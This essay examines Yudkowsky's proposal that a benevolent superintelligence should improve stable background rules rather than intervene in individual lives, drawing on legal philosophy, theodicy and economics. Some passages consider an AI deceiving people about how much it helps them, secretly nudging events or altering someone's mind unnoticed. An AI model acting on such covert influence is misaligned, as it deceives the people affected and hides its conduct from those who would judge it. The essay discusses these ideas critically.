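# Should a benevolent superintelligence act through stable rules or help case by case?

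## What the proposal says and where it comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, proposed in several texts between 2004 and 2009 that a benevolent superintelligence should help people mainly by improving the rules by which the world works, and then leave individual lives alone. People could learn the new rules, as they have learned how gravity and fire behave, and use them to shape their own futures. The rival view is that such an AI should step in wherever it could make a particular person's life go better. Yudkowsky set out his idea in passages of a paragraph or two, usually within essays on broader subjects.

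A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human or human institution at nearly every task. The statistician I. J. Good, in a 1965 passage that Yudkowsky later quoted, described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". The debate over rules and individual help assumes that the superintelligence is benevolent and competent, meaning that it wants people's lives to go well and can do what it sets out to do. This is a large assumption, and Yudkowsky did not take it for granted. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) ranked choosing "something nice to do with the AI" as easier than designing a goal system that does not wipe out the human species, and he compared arguing about the choice to planning the victory party before winning the battle.

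A superintelligence could help people by changing a background rule, meaning a lasting regularity in how the world behaves that is the same for everyone, or through case-by-case intervention, meaning action chosen to improve the outcome of one particular person or situation. In a mountain town where most people climb, it could create a new background rule by changing human bodies so that broken bones heal in a day. This would apply to everyone, careful or reckless, whether or not they were hurt climbing. Nothing else about falling would change, so a long enough drop would still kill. If it instead intervened case by case, bones would still take weeks to heal, but it would watch the cliffs and catch the climbers it chose to catch. It might choose very well, letting a teenager take a bruising fall that will teach him to check his knots and catching a woman who would have died.

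### Three things called a rule

Yudkowsky's rules are regularities of the world, which he described in 2004 as "apparent behaviors of Nature, not legal regulations". People in the first town can't choose whether to obey the rule that bones heal. By contrast, if the town council forbids climbing without a rope, some climbers will ignore the ban, and somebody will have to decide what to do about them.

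People also use "rule" for a constraint that programmers write into the AI itself, such as an instruction never to touch a climber. The best-known examples are the Three Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Yudkowsky attacked this approach in the same 2004 paper. He argued that such commandments make sense only to a listener with a human mind to fill in the gaps, and that even a perfect transfer would leave out whatever the programmers forgot to list. If human values have 245 components and the programmers convey only ten of them to the AI's utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, the AI will, he argued, completely disregard the other 235. Favouring background rules for the world is consistent with thinking commandments for the AI hopeless, and Yudkowsky held both views.

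The two are connected in one respect. A regularity that a superintelligence maintains will hold only as long as the superintelligence makes no exceptions, so the healing of bones in the first town depends on the AI's restraint. Yudkowsky wanted that restraint to come from the AI's values rather than from a commandment.

### The Sysop

His earlier picture of a well-meaning superintelligence put much less weight on restraint. Yudkowsky (2000) described a "Sysop Mind", named after the system operator who runs a shared computer, in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*. This appeared in March 2000 on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical technology. He was arguing with D. den Otter, who wanted to gather a group of people and copy all their minds into computers at once, before somebody else's AI or nanotechnology killed them. The Sysop would give den Otter the chance to copy and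 upgrade his mind. It would not let him harm anyone, so it would probably route his dealings with the physical world through a "Sysop API", an interface that passes on permitted requests and refuses the rest. Yudkowsky doubted that this would feel constricting, because any goal that did not contradict the Sysop's own should be as easy to accomplish as if one were the Sysop.

Den Otter asked who would monitor the Sysop, and how the public would react if a government fitted everyone with a chip to correct their behaviour. Yudkowsky (2000) answered in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*: "Screw personal independence and all such slogans". He wrote that rationality was the principle that counted, and that such a system was unacceptable in human hands because humans had evolved to be corruptible. Den Otter had also suggested a compromise in which the machines bring everyone to about the same level and then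 shut themselves down, and eight years later Yudkowsky wrote something close to this himself.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) argued for a single Sysop for the whole Solar System. If many superintelligences each ran a separate community, one would eventually prove to be an aggressor and take over everything undefended. But if every community had perfect defences, nobody could rescue people tortured by their own rulers. Beyond preventing such harms, the Sysop would stay out of sight, because "Omnipotence does not imply meddlesomeness". People could do anything they wanted with the matter they controlled, but someone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at another person's house would get an "illegal operation" error.

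The later proposal kept the wish for an unobtrusive power and the view that programmers should not settle the matter. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, insisted that nobody would program a Sysop into its role, and that a Sysop was a friendly superintelligence that had itself decided on the arrangement. But the Sysop acts as a policeman, blocking abuse one attempted act at a time. It also makes wishes easy to fulfil, with no stated limit on how much it does for anyone, and Yudkowsky did not ask that its workings be few or easy to learn. In the mountain town, a Sysop would stop one climber from cutting another's rope and would presumably lift anyone who asked to the summit, whereas faster healing does neither.

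### The 2004 version

By 2004 Yudkowsky was asking what goal to give a superintelligence. His answer was coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV: the AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, so a friend who knows where the diamond is does not help him by handing over box A. Fred could answer harder questions only after years of learning and reflection, and the AI would have to estimate what he would conclude, which is the "extrapolated" part. The "coherent" part limits the AI to matters on which people's extrapolated wishes largely agree. A later reference entry, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example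 that nearly everyone would object to an AI turning them into paperclips, but they might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent the former and not intervene in the latter.

Yudkowsky meant CEV as an "initial dynamic", a starting design that works out what arrangement people want and replaces itself if they want a different one. He thought CEV might also function reasonably well as "a Nice Place To Live" with a few additions, including the proposal about rules. Under this proposal, an AI acting on humanity's extrapolated wishes should choose a small set of universal background rules rather than optimize every detail of individual lives. The rules should preferably operate in ways people can understand, so that people can predict and manipulate their world. There should also be few enough rules for a person to learn them all in a reasonable time. Yudkowsky thought this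 would make the future more comprehensible than any modern legal system.

His example of a background rule already in force is ageing: as time goes on you become weaker and sicker, slowly lose neurons, and die. He called this the "diametric opposite" of what he would prefer. Ageing has dreadful effects, but it is a good example because it has the form he wanted. It applies to everyone, people plan careers and families around it, and nobody seriously supposes that it was aimed at them. People already live under impersonal rules that nobody chose for their benefit, and the proposal would keep the rules impersonal but change what they do.

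After listing these features, Yudkowsky immediately argued against building them into the AI. They are complex, which adds work, and they are guesses, which adds to the chance of error. They are also a means to an end, and matter only if humanity wants to live in a world run by its own extrapolated wishes, which it may not. A decent starting design should be able to work them out for itself, and if programmers built them in, later generations might find them hard to remove. His last reason was that they are "too much fun to speculate about". He admitted that he had confused the starting design with the Nice Place to Live, and that his thinking had moved on within two days of writing the essay.

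The proposal is a guess about what people would choose on reflection, and engineers are not supposed to implement it directly. Showing that fixed rules would make for a poor world would not refute CEV, because CEV could work exactly as Yudkowsky hoped and produce a world without such rules.

### The 2008 and 2009 versions

The next version came out of a dispute with the economist Robin Hanson, who thought many people would see the attempt to build such an AI as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky (2008), in *What I Think, If Not Why*, replied with a list of his positions and deliberately left out the arguments for them. In one entry, he described himself as strongly individualistic and wrote that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better and tried to do things on his behalf. When he tried to picture what a beneficial superintelligence ought to do, he saw it setting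 up a world that works by better rules, fading into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and finally vanishing when people no longer needed it. He added that nobody could fairly call this a god to rule over us unless they also called the present fact of ageing and death a malevolent god.

The AI's disappearance departs less from his earlier thinking than it seems to, since in 2004 he had already described CEV as a breathing space in which humanity could grow up. He did not explain what would keep bones healing in a day once the AI had gone. Perhaps people could by then manage such things themselves.

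Yudkowsky (2009) gave the fullest statement of the proposal in *Free to Optimize*, drawing on the way courts follow precedent. The essay belongs to his "Fun Theory" series, which asks what would make life worth living in a much better future. He describes two ways that help from a much stronger agent can harm a weaker one. The help can be so strong that it "optimizes away the links" between the person's choices and the outcome, as when a climber would reach the summit whatever she did. Or people can come to believe that help is so reliable that they no longer feel any pressure to use their own strength. Yudkowsky gives the example of a child with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund, who doesn't need to do much and sometimes does little, though he grants that not every child who gets too much help is weakened by it.

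The loss of motivation depends on how much people believe the AI will help them, so an AI might try to avoid it by lying about this. Yudkowsky rejected this approach because people can want to actually steer their own lives, and a successful deception would leave that wish unfulfilled even if they felt content.

He then observed that people pray even if there aren't any gods, so one can imagine what they would do if something in the world really resembled one. Yet nobody prays to gravity to ignore an aeroplane. People understand how gravity works, know that it doesn't adapt to individuals' needs, and use it for their own purposes. A climber in the mountain town where an AI picks whom to catch has good reason to wonder what it thinks of her, and perhaps to plead with it. In the town where bones heal in a day, she has nobody to plead with and does better to study falls. Yudkowsky therefore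 suggested "the gift of a world that works on improved rules", which would be stable and understandable enough for people to manipulate, with no meddling gods beyond that.

Later in January 2009 Yudkowsky, in *31 Laws of Fun*, condensed the series into advice for novelists and futurists who want to imagine a world where people might want to live. The inhabitants should make their own destinies and not be the pawns of more powerful gods. "One simple solution", he wrote, would be stable rules that are the same for everyone, so that success depends on a good initial choice of rules and not on pressure applied to individual lives. Another law, which gives some idea of the rules he would pick, is that the penalty for a mistake should be in proportion to it. A hand on a hot stove may still blister, but a moment's inattention should not leave anyone unable to walk for life. Bones that heal in a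 day fit this law, because the fall still hurts but the climber loses a day on the mountain instead of a season.

### How firmly Yudkowsky holds it

None of these texts presents the idea with much confidence. In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that for all he knew he might scrap CEV entirely the following year. He was also wary of the subject as a distraction from the technical work, so he required members of his mailing list to donate to his institute if they wanted to argue about what world CEV would produce. The rates ranged from $10 for 48 hours to $1,000 for a pass lasting until the Singularity, his term for the arrival of minds smarter than human ones. In 2008 he called the picture of better rules a thought of his "merely human" mind and repeated that he had no business programming it into an AI.

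The 2009 essay has the most careful wording. Yudkowsky writes there that improved rules "may or may not be the best way of helping" and offers them as a lower bound, meaning that any alternative ought to be at least as good unless the idea had some terrible flaw he had missed. This leaves room for a better arrangement, including one with a good deal of case-by-case help.

Yudkowsky has since become less favorable to CEV. The Arbital entry presents it as something to attempt only with great confidence in one's ability to align an AI, and not with the first one anybody builds. In a note added in 2023, he wrote that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans" to try implementing at all. This does little to weaken the proposal about rules, because whether the first mountain town would be a better place to live than the second does not depend on how the AI got its goals.

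### Four properties

Taken together, the texts propose rules that are general, stable, understandable and not adjusted to individuals. A rule can have some of these properties and lack others. If bones healed in a day only for people born in one town, the rule would be stable and easy to understand but not general. If healing took a day this year and a month the next, the rule would not be stable, and nobody could plan a climbing career around it. Yudkowsky still wanted the rules to change if people objected strongly, writing of CEV in 2004, "If we scream, the rules change."

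Understandability requires that people can understand the rule itself. A rule that makes the speed of healing depend on four hundred facts about blood chemistry fails this requirement, even if it applies to everyone alike. A reply in the discussion under *Free to Optimize* points out that the process that produced the rules can be far beyond human comprehension, as long as humans can follow the resulting rules.

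The last property is easy to confuse with generality. Suppose the AI in the second town announces that it will catch any climber who would benefit overall from being caught. This principle covers everybody, never needs to change, and is easy to learn. But to apply it, the AI has to assess each climber at each fall, including her character and prospects, and she can't predict what it will conclude. Gravity also treats climbers differently, since it pulls harder on heavier ones, but its pull doesn't depend on whether a fall would do them good.

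## The case for rules over individual help

A rule that ignores whether a particular fall would do a climber good will sometimes give a worse result than a decision about that one fall. Anyone who prefers rules has to explain why people should accept those worse results, especially when the decision-maker is wise and well-meaning. Lawyers have long experience explaining this, because courts in the English legal tradition follow earlier decisions even when they think those decisions were mistaken.

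### Planning

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky recalls that he long thought stare decisis, the legal doctrine that courts should follow precedent, was about respect for the past. It seemed as odd to him as binding engineers to the designs of earlier engineers, since later judges should know more. He changed his mind when he learned the standard rationale, which is that people need to know the legal consequences of a contract or a course of action before they commit themselves. On this view, the law's purpose is to give people a predictable setting in which they can improve their own lives.

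The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* argues that some of the usual justifications for following precedent are weaker than they look. The principle of treating like cases alike doesn't justify repeating a mistake, because deciding wrongly against a second litigant does nothing for the first. The appeal to people's expectations is circular, because people are entitled to expect courts to follow precedent only if courts have some independent reason to follow it. A better justification is that precedent makes courts more predictable. Because judges err and disagree, a litigant can't work out the right answer and assume that the court will reach it, but an informed outsider can estimate what courts will do if they stick to past decisions.

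Even a competent superintelligence that didn't make judges' mistakes would have a reason to follow precedent, because people would find its decisions harder to predict than a judge's. A comment under *Free to Optimize* points out that people can predict judges because they think in much the same way, and that they would do less well with a mind smarter than their own. For example, a climber can guess what a mountain guide will think of her knots, but not how a superintelligence would judge her fall.

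Precedent is also less strict than gravity. A court can "distinguish" a precedent, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in some relevant fact, as long as the precedent's rule, narrowed to exclude the new case, would still support the original result. Even a lower court with no power to overrule the precedent can do this. No two climbers are exactly alike, so a superintelligence that followed precedent as courts do might end up deciding every fall on its merits, whereas Yudkowsky's proposal needs firmer rules.

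The economist Friedrich Hayek applied the argument from predictability to government as a whole. Writing in 1944, he did not want governments to keep directing entire economies after the war. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), he wanted general rules, fixed in advance and aimed at nobody in particular, which officials could apply without predicting the specific effects. Officials know little about individual circumstances, but such rules let the people who do know plan for themselves. A superintelligence would know the circumstances, so this reason for rules would not apply to it. Plato had argued in the *Statesman* that rules are rigid and inferior to intelligence applied to the case at hand, and that people should settle for them only when they can't find or trust an expert. A benevolent and competent superintelligence would be such an expert.

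Hayek also argued, in 1960, that I am hardly subject to another person's will if I use his rules "as I might use my knowledge of a law of nature". Yudkowsky later wrote something very similar about gravity. But Hayek added the condition that the lawgiver "does not know of my existence" or of the effects the rules will have on my plans. A superintelligence can't meet this condition. When it decides how fast bones should heal, it may foresee which climbers will move on to harder routes and which of them will die there. It could even choose the healing rule that gives a particular woman the life it wants for her. The rule would look to her like any other law of nature, and she could plan by it just as well, but she could not be sure that the superintelligence hadn't chosen it to shape her life.

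The legal philosopher Lon Fuller put more weight on respect. In the 1960s he listed eight requirements for governing by rules. The rules must be general, public, prospective, coherent, clear, stable and possible to comply with, and officials must follow them. Yudkowsky's properties overlap with several of these. Gravity meets the last requirement automatically because no official applies it, but a rule maintained by a superintelligence meets it only if the superintelligence restrains itself. Fuller thought that judging a man by secret or retroactive laws conveys "indifference to his powers of self-determination". A ruler who knew everything could insult people in this way as easily as an ignorant one. But Fuller was objecting to judgment and punishment, and a climber whom the AI catches without warning has suffered no penalty. She can complain only that it treated her own preparations as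 irrelevant, and she may not mind that if it saved her from a fall.

Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, argued that respecting human dignity entails "treating humans as persons capable of planning and plotting their future". Predictable law helps to do this, however much the ruler knows. But Raz did not think that predictability made laws good. He compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which serves good and bad purposes equally well. Ageing shows that a background rule can be general, stable and dreadful. Raz also called the rule of law a negative virtue, because it protects people from evils that only law could have created. Similarly, a superintelligence that keeps its rules steady mostly spares people an uncertainty that it brought with it, since they could already plan around a stable natural world before it arrived. Any improvement on that earlier world must therefore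 come from what the rules do.

Predictability alone does not require general rules. An AI that knew every climber could truthfully tell each one in advance what it would do if she fell. She could then plan around the AI as confidently as she plans around gravity, even if it treated every climber differently.

### Learning

In *Providence and the Problem of Evil* (1998), the philosopher Richard Swinburne considered a similar arrangement while trying to explain why a good God would permit disease, earthquakes and other natural evils. He began by claiming that people can choose seriously between good and bad only if they know what their actions will do, then asked how God could give them this knowledge.

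God could plant beliefs in people about what their actions will do. A woman sailing round the world would always be sure which way to steer, and perhaps also that pulling in the sail carried a 30 per cent chance of capsizing. Swinburne grants that this might just count as knowledge, but it would have much weaker support than beliefs drawn from experience, and she could never choose to go looking for it. Alternatively, God could answer questions. Someone asks how to kill John and reads on a screen that shooting John will kill him. The questioner must then believe that another agent decides to produce the effects of his actions, and that this agent controls both his life and John's. Swinburne thinks the questioner would also feel that a perfectly good being was overseeing his every movement, and that this would leave him no real choice between good and bad.

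Swinburne argues that God must therefore provide natural processes with regularities "of a simple recognizable kind". People who see someone eat toadstools and suffer stomach pains can then warn children, neglect to warn them, or serve toadstools to an enemy. They can discover through laborious study of records that people exposed to blue asbestos died of asbestosis thirty years later, and so protect the next generation. He also argues that people can evade responsibility for an action when its effects are in doubt, as smokers can while the link with cancer remains uncertain.

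Case-by-case rescue would interfere with this kind of learning. Suppose a certain knot often fails, and the AI quietly catches nine of every ten climbers who fall because of it. The other climbers will see one death where there would have been ten and conclude that the knot is fairly safe. It is fairly safe for the people the AI would catch, but climbers can't tell who those people are. If bones healed in a day instead, climbers could still find out which knots fail. In the eighteenth century, David Hume replied to arguments of this kind that a few secret corrections could do a great deal of good without disturbing anyone's ability to learn, and the knot example works only if there are many corrections.

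Swinburne needed to defend actual suffering as well as regularity, and his argument for suffering is harder to accept. *Swinburne's response to the problem of evil*, a set of University of Notre Dame course notes, raises the objection that God could have made the consequences of wrong choices much less bad. Swinburne replies that people who could benefit but never harm each other would have "only very limited responsibility for each other". Yudkowsky, who wants penalties in proportion to mistakes, can accept the argument for regularity without the argument for suffering, since a child learns about stoves about as well from a blister as from a ruined hand.

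One difficulty for the proposal is that everyone in the town where bones heal in a day may know that a superintelligence keeps them healing. By Swinburne's reasoning, they should then regard it as in control of their lives, much as if it had answered them on a screen. He avoided this problem for God because people can study nature without supposing that anybody is behind it. People might come to see Yudkowsky's superintelligence the same way, since it fades into the background, but the generation that watched it change the rules probably would not.

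C. S. Lewis (1940), in *Divine Omnipotence*, a chapter of *The Problem of Pain*, adds that people have to share the world they learn about. A world with only one inhabitant could rearrange itself at every moment to suit him, but a second person could not act in it at all. Fixed matter cannot please everyone either, since a road that runs downhill for one traveller runs uphill for another coming the other way. Lewis then imagines God correcting every misuse of freedom, so that a wooden beam goes soft as grass when someone swings it at a neighbour, and the air does not carry lies. He argues that, taken to its conclusion, this would prevent the brain from even forming a wicked thought, and there would be no free will.

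Lewis imagines a beam that softens whenever someone uses it as a weapon, and Yudkowsky's early Sysop would have blocked attacks in much the same way. Lewis complains that matter near a wicked man would be liable to change unpredictably. This seems wrong if the beam always softens when used as a weapon, because people would learn that about beams, as they learn that glass breaks. The objection that people could no longer do wrong is sounder, though many people would gladly give up the freedom to attack each other this way.

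Lewis compares the corrected world to a game of chess. A player can give up a castle, or sometimes let his opponent take back a careless move. But if he lets his opponent take back every move, and removes his own pieces whenever they are inconvenient, there is no game. The difference between the first two concessions matters for Yudkowsky's proposal. Giving up a castle changes the opening position, and the player can then play in earnest, which is roughly what a superintelligence does when it improves a background rule. Letting the opponent take back a move is an intervention in the game itself. Lewis permits both, and asks only that miracles be "extremely rare". His argument therefore applies to a helper that steps in constantly, but has little force against one that catches a single climber a year.

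### Keeping a pattern in place

How often a helper must step in depends on what it is trying to achieve. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that some aims would require it to step in constantly. Essential Scholars (2023), in an introduction to his work, describes his best-known example, which starts with whatever distribution of money the reader thinks is just. Fans then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain. He grows rich and the original distribution is gone, but the fans got what they paid for and everyone else has as much as before. Anyone who wants to restore the distribution must stop people from spending their money as they choose. Nozick concluded that nobody could maintain such a pattern "without continuous interference with people's lives".

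A superintelligence that wanted all climbers in the mountain town to be equally successful would have the same trouble. Some climbers would train harder, hire a better guide, or lose interest, and it would have to keep making adjustments. A background rule that bones heal in a day needs no such adjustments, because it applies whatever people choose to do and is compatible with any distribution of success. But the superintelligence has to accept the distribution that results. If it revised the rule each time people's choices led to a distribution it disliked, it would again be interfering continually.

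Less ambitious patterns take less interference to maintain. Pomona College's *Philosophy 33*, notes for a course that covers Nozick, observes that truly equal educational opportunity would require a lot of interference with people's liberty, whereas a minimum standard for public schools would require much less. A helper that wanted only to prevent deaths from falling could leave climbers alone until one was about to die. Nozick also objected to forced taxation, but a superintelligence might be able to catch a climber without taking anything from anyone. His argument is therefore strong against a helper that steers whole lives towards chosen results, but much weaker against one that only provides a safety net.

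### Pleading and neediness

Even a safety net may tempt people to try to influence the helper instead of solving their own problems. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1990) studied this temptation inside business firms. They granted that a firm can reduce the harm done by corrupt or foolish bosses by replacing them, but argued that even honest and wise bosses cause losses when they have discretion, because their subordinates will try to influence them. They called these losses influence costs.

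An employee who hopes for promotion may polish his credentials when he should be doing his job. Others withhold or distort information, so the boss makes worse decisions. Firms defend themselves by limiting managers' discretion, for instance by promoting people largely on seniority, but then they sometimes put less qualified people in important posts. Milgrom and Roberts describe the conglomerate Tenneco, which bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and resolved to run it as an independent subsidiary. Within a year it had lost 34 per cent of Houston's management and 25 per cent of its exploration staff. Milgrom and Roberts think Tenneco's executives most likely intervened too much, because of both their own misjudgments and pressure from other divisions that envied Houston's pay. That is a plausible reading of a single case.

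The boss can't solve the problem by announcing that she will ignore all attempts at influence. Suppose she promises to promote whoever is most productive, in order to motivate her staff. By the time a position opens, the work has been done, and the firm will do better if she promotes the person with the best qualifications. The staff can foresee this, so they work on their qualifications from the start. Economists call such a promise dynamically inconsistent, meaning that the person who made it will later have good reason to break it.

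Much of this depends on the boss relying on her subordinates for information, which they can slant. A superintelligence that can't be fooled would learn nothing from a plea, and a climber wouldn't benefit from exaggerating her fear. People who understood this would presumably stop pleading, but others might continue and would still waste their time.

But even people who can't fake a need for help can deliberately put themselves in need of it. If the superintelligence catches climbers who would otherwise die, a climber who leaves her rope at home and falls really would die without its help. A benevolent helper that decides at the moment of the fall has every reason to catch her, and she can work this out before she sets off. This is the boss's problem of timing again, but without deception, and it is one source of the worry that people will come to rely on rescue.

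Milgrom and Roberts say that a boss can't commit herself because nobody can write a contract that covers every eventuality, but a superintelligence might be able to settle its whole policy in advance, including which reckless climbers it would let fall. It would then have to watch some people die whom it could easily have saved. Or it could try to tell careless climbers from calculating ones and refuse only the latter, but then everybody would live with a power that was always examining their motives. Neither option seems attractive. Under a background rule, people might still climb more recklessly because injuries would do them less harm, but nobody could make her bones heal faster by becoming needier than her neighbour.

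Rules invite some petitioning as well. Yudkowsky wanted the rules to change if people objected strongly enough, which gives people a reason to organise. Old people might campaign for slower ageing, and climbers for faster healing. Milgrom and Roberts extend their theory to governments, where businesses spend heavily to obtain tariffs and monopolies. People have less reason to petition over a rule that is the same for everyone, since no one can obtain a private exception.

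### Results or agency

Some of these arguments rest on the results that rules produce. They include Hayek's point about ignorant officials, the theory of influence costs, and much of the case for precedent, to the extent that predictable decisions help people's plans succeed. If a superintelligence could get equally good results by stepping in case by case, these arguments would give it no reason to hold back. Most of them weaken as the helper becomes more capable. The worry about neediness weakens least, because it arises from the helper's kindness and would remain even with perfect information.

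Fuller, Raz, Swinburne and Lewis valued people's capacity to plan, learn and choose for its own sake. Nozick held a similar view, though he would have spoken of rights. For all of them, the fact that a helper would have chosen better doesn't answer the objection to interference. Their arguments therefore don't weaken as the helper improves, but unlike arguments from results, they require some idea of how much agency is worth when the alternative is a death. Lewis comes closest to giving a figure when he says exceptions should be "extremely rare", but that doesn't settle whether saving a falling climber should be one of them.

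## The case for helping individuals wherever it does good

People who favour individual help consider the falling climber an easy case. The superintelligence can see that she is about to die, and it could catch her without harm or loss to itself or anybody else. If a man within arm's reach let her fall because he preferred the world to run on general principles, people would think him monstrous. The superintelligence has less excuse than him, because it can be surer both that she will die and that it can save her.

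Philosophers have argued over the same issue in discussing why God permits evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Evil* grants that free will may be valuable but notes that almost everyone would think it seriously wrong not to prevent a terrible crime when one could. It then considers Swinburne's view that people need the power to do each other serious harm. Swinburne would surely agree that an ordinary person should stop a horrendous crime if he can, and it would be strange if gaining more power eventually meant that he should let such crimes happen.

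A defender of rules can answer that a superintelligence could step in far more often than a human bystander. A bystander might catch one climber in his life, so other climbers will go on checking their knots, but they might stop if a superintelligence could catch all of them.

The philosopher William Rowe argues in *Peter Van Inwagen on the Problem of Evil* (2008) that a perfectly good being with unlimited power and knowledge would prevent any intense suffering it foresaw, unless doing so would lose some greater good or permit something equally bad or worse. His best-known example is a fawn that is badly burned in a forest fire started by lightning and takes five days to die. Even helping it to die on the first day would be a mercy. By this standard, anyone who defends withholding help has to name the greater good that a rescue would destroy, and a single rescue destroys very little.

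### Hume's small touches

In Part XI of Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), the sceptic Philo lists four causes of most of the world's suffering and says that none looks necessary. Three are matters of design. Pain drives creatures to act, though a drop in pleasure would be enough. Nature gives creatures barely enough abilities to survive, and gives humans too little diligence. Natural processes are also poorly regulated, so people get drought or flood instead of the rain they need. A designer could correct all three by changing background rules, which is roughly what Yudkowsky wants a superintelligence to do.

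Philo also complains that the world runs by general laws without exceptions. He admits that nobody could use reason to conduct their life if a separate decision governed every event. But much of life already looks irregular, because health, sickness and storms have causes that people can't see. A being who knew "the secret springs of the universe" could turn these accidents to good without anyone noticing. A fleet on a useful errand might always meet a fair wind, and good rulers might enjoy sound health and long lives. "Some small touches given to Caligula's brain in his infancy" might have made that cruel emperor as good as Trajan, one of Rome's best. A slightly higher wave might have drowned Julius Caesar and restored liberty to a large part of mankind.

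Some events are unpredictable even without intervention, which is a good reply to the arguments from planning and learning. A sailor who can't predict the wind loses nothing when somebody chooses it for him. In the mountain town, loose rocks fall without warning, and a superintelligence could nudge one so that it misses a climber, who couldn't have planned around it anyway.

The superintelligence could do only a limited amount of good this way before people noticed. Suppose falling rocks kill about 50 people a year across a mountain range. Chance alone will typically move the figure by about seven in either direction, so nobody could tell from one year's deaths that the superintelligence had saved five people. If it saved all 50, everybody would notice. It could hide more of its help by starting early, since people who had only ever known the lower figure would assume it was natural. But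 even they would be puzzled by a mountain where rocks fall all day and never hit anyone. Similarly, if useful fleets always met fair winds, captains would eventually find out and take on useful errands to get those winds.

Hume avoids this problem by choosing people on whom a great deal depends. A few interventions in the lives of emperors could change history, whereas protecting ordinary people from ordinary accidents would take a great many. But his examples are unpleasant, since one rewrites an infant's character and another kills a man. A power that looked for the easiest way to do good unnoticed might often end up altering someone's mind.

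Hume asked whether the world gives evidence of a good God, and he allowed that Providence might have good reasons, unknown to us, for not interfering. A believer can take some comfort from that, but people deciding how a superintelligence should behave can't rely on unknown reasons, because they would be choosing restraint themselves and ought to know why.

### Rule worship

*Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, by the philosopher J. J. C. Smart (1956), is the best-known statement of the view that rules are a poor reason for letting harm happen. Utilitarians judge right and wrong by consequences. Smart called those who judge each action by its own consequences "extreme" utilitarians. "Restricted" utilitarians judge actions by rules, and judge only the rules by their consequences. Philosophers now usually call the two views act and rule utilitarianism.

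Smart imagines that following a certain rule gives the best result in 99 per cent of cases, and that we know we are facing one of the others. He thinks it monstrous to obey the rule anyway when breaking it would prevent avoidable misery, and calls this "superstitious rule-worship". John Stuart Mill had compared moral rules to the nautical almanac, which saves sailors from working out the positions of the stars for themselves. In Smart's version of the comparison, the almanac is right 99 times in 100, while a long calculation is always right. Smart accepts that a sailor in a hurry may still use the almanac, but thinks it foolish to steer by it after doing the calculation and being sure of the result.

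Smart allowed that people often have good reason to stick to rules. They may have no time to think, like a man who dives in to save a stranger from drowning. They may be biased, like an unhappy husband considering divorce who exaggerates his own misery and underestimates the harm to his children. They may also make mistakes in their reasoning. A benevolent and competent superintelligence would have none of these reasons to rely on rules, because it could work out which act is best in each case.

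Smart also considered how breaking rules affects what people expect. Breaking a promise weakens faith in promises, and he thought this was normally reason enough to keep one. He therefore imagined a case without that effect. A friend dying on a desert island makes him promise to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, he sees that a hospital could do more good with the money, and nobody else knows about the promise. Smart concluded that he ought to give the money to the hospital, though he was fairly sure that in practice he would keep his word, partly because he would be uncomfortable lying about it. A superintelligence that secretly nudged a rock would have the same justification, and presumably would not feel that discomfort.

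The economist John Harsanyi, who defended rule utilitarianism in the 1970s, thought that act utilitarians overlook how people adjust in advance to the rules they know others follow. If everyone knew that people would break promises whenever doing so did slightly more good, few would start work on the basis of a promise, even if nobody had broken one yet. On this view, one should compare whole policies, meaning what the superintelligence would do in every possible situation.

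Harsanyi's argument may apply even to secret rescues. People can't adjust to what they don't know about, but people in the mountain town may well know what kind of superintelligence they have. If it saves people whenever it can do so unnoticed, a climber who understands this will count on being rescued, even though she never sees it happen. The superintelligence could prevent this only by misleading her about its values.

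Smart gives the example of a man who, during a drought, secretly waters some flowers that he gives to a home for old ladies. Smart thinks there is something to be said for and against this. But if most people reasoned as the man does, he should not water the flowers, because whatever is rational for him would be rational for all of them. A superintelligence that decides thousands of cases is in a similar position. If it finds a reason for one secret rescue, it will find the same reason in every similar case, so it has to consider the effects of all of them together.

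Smart could accept all this. He would count any carelessness that rescues caused as a harm, and would recommend a policy with rescues if it still did more good overall. So his charge of rule worship doesn't apply to people who favour fixed rules because they think those rules make the best policy overall. It applies to someone who cares only about doing good and still favours fixed rules, while conceding that a policy with exceptions would do more good once every effect is counted.

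People who value agency for its own sake care about more than consequences. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Smart argued that any morality not based on consequences must sometimes lead to avoidable human misery, and he attributed some of these cases to superstitious rule worship. But wanting some control over one's own life isn't obviously superstitious.

In 2000, the philosopher Brad Hooker defended the rules that would have the best results if nearly everyone in each new generation came to accept them. He took into account how hard rules are to teach, which favours simple ones. A superintelligence could follow a code of any length, but a simple code would help people predict what it will do. Hooker answered the charge of rule worship by starting from the question of which moral theory best fits the convictions people hold on reflection, rather than from the aim of doing the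 most good. He could therefore keep a rule that sometimes does less good without contradicting himself. This doesn't help a strict defender of rules much, because most people are firmly convinced that one should save a life when it is easy. Hooker's own code requires people to prevent disasters even if they have to break other rules.

### Irregular worlds

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen treats regularity as valuable in itself. He wanted to explain why God would let animals suffer, including those that lived long before humans. *The Problem of Evil*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes his "anti-irregularity defense". He suggests that any world with higher animals either contains a great deal of animal suffering or is "massively irregular", because God keeps interrupting the course of nature, and that massive irregularity is a defect at least as great as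 the suffering.

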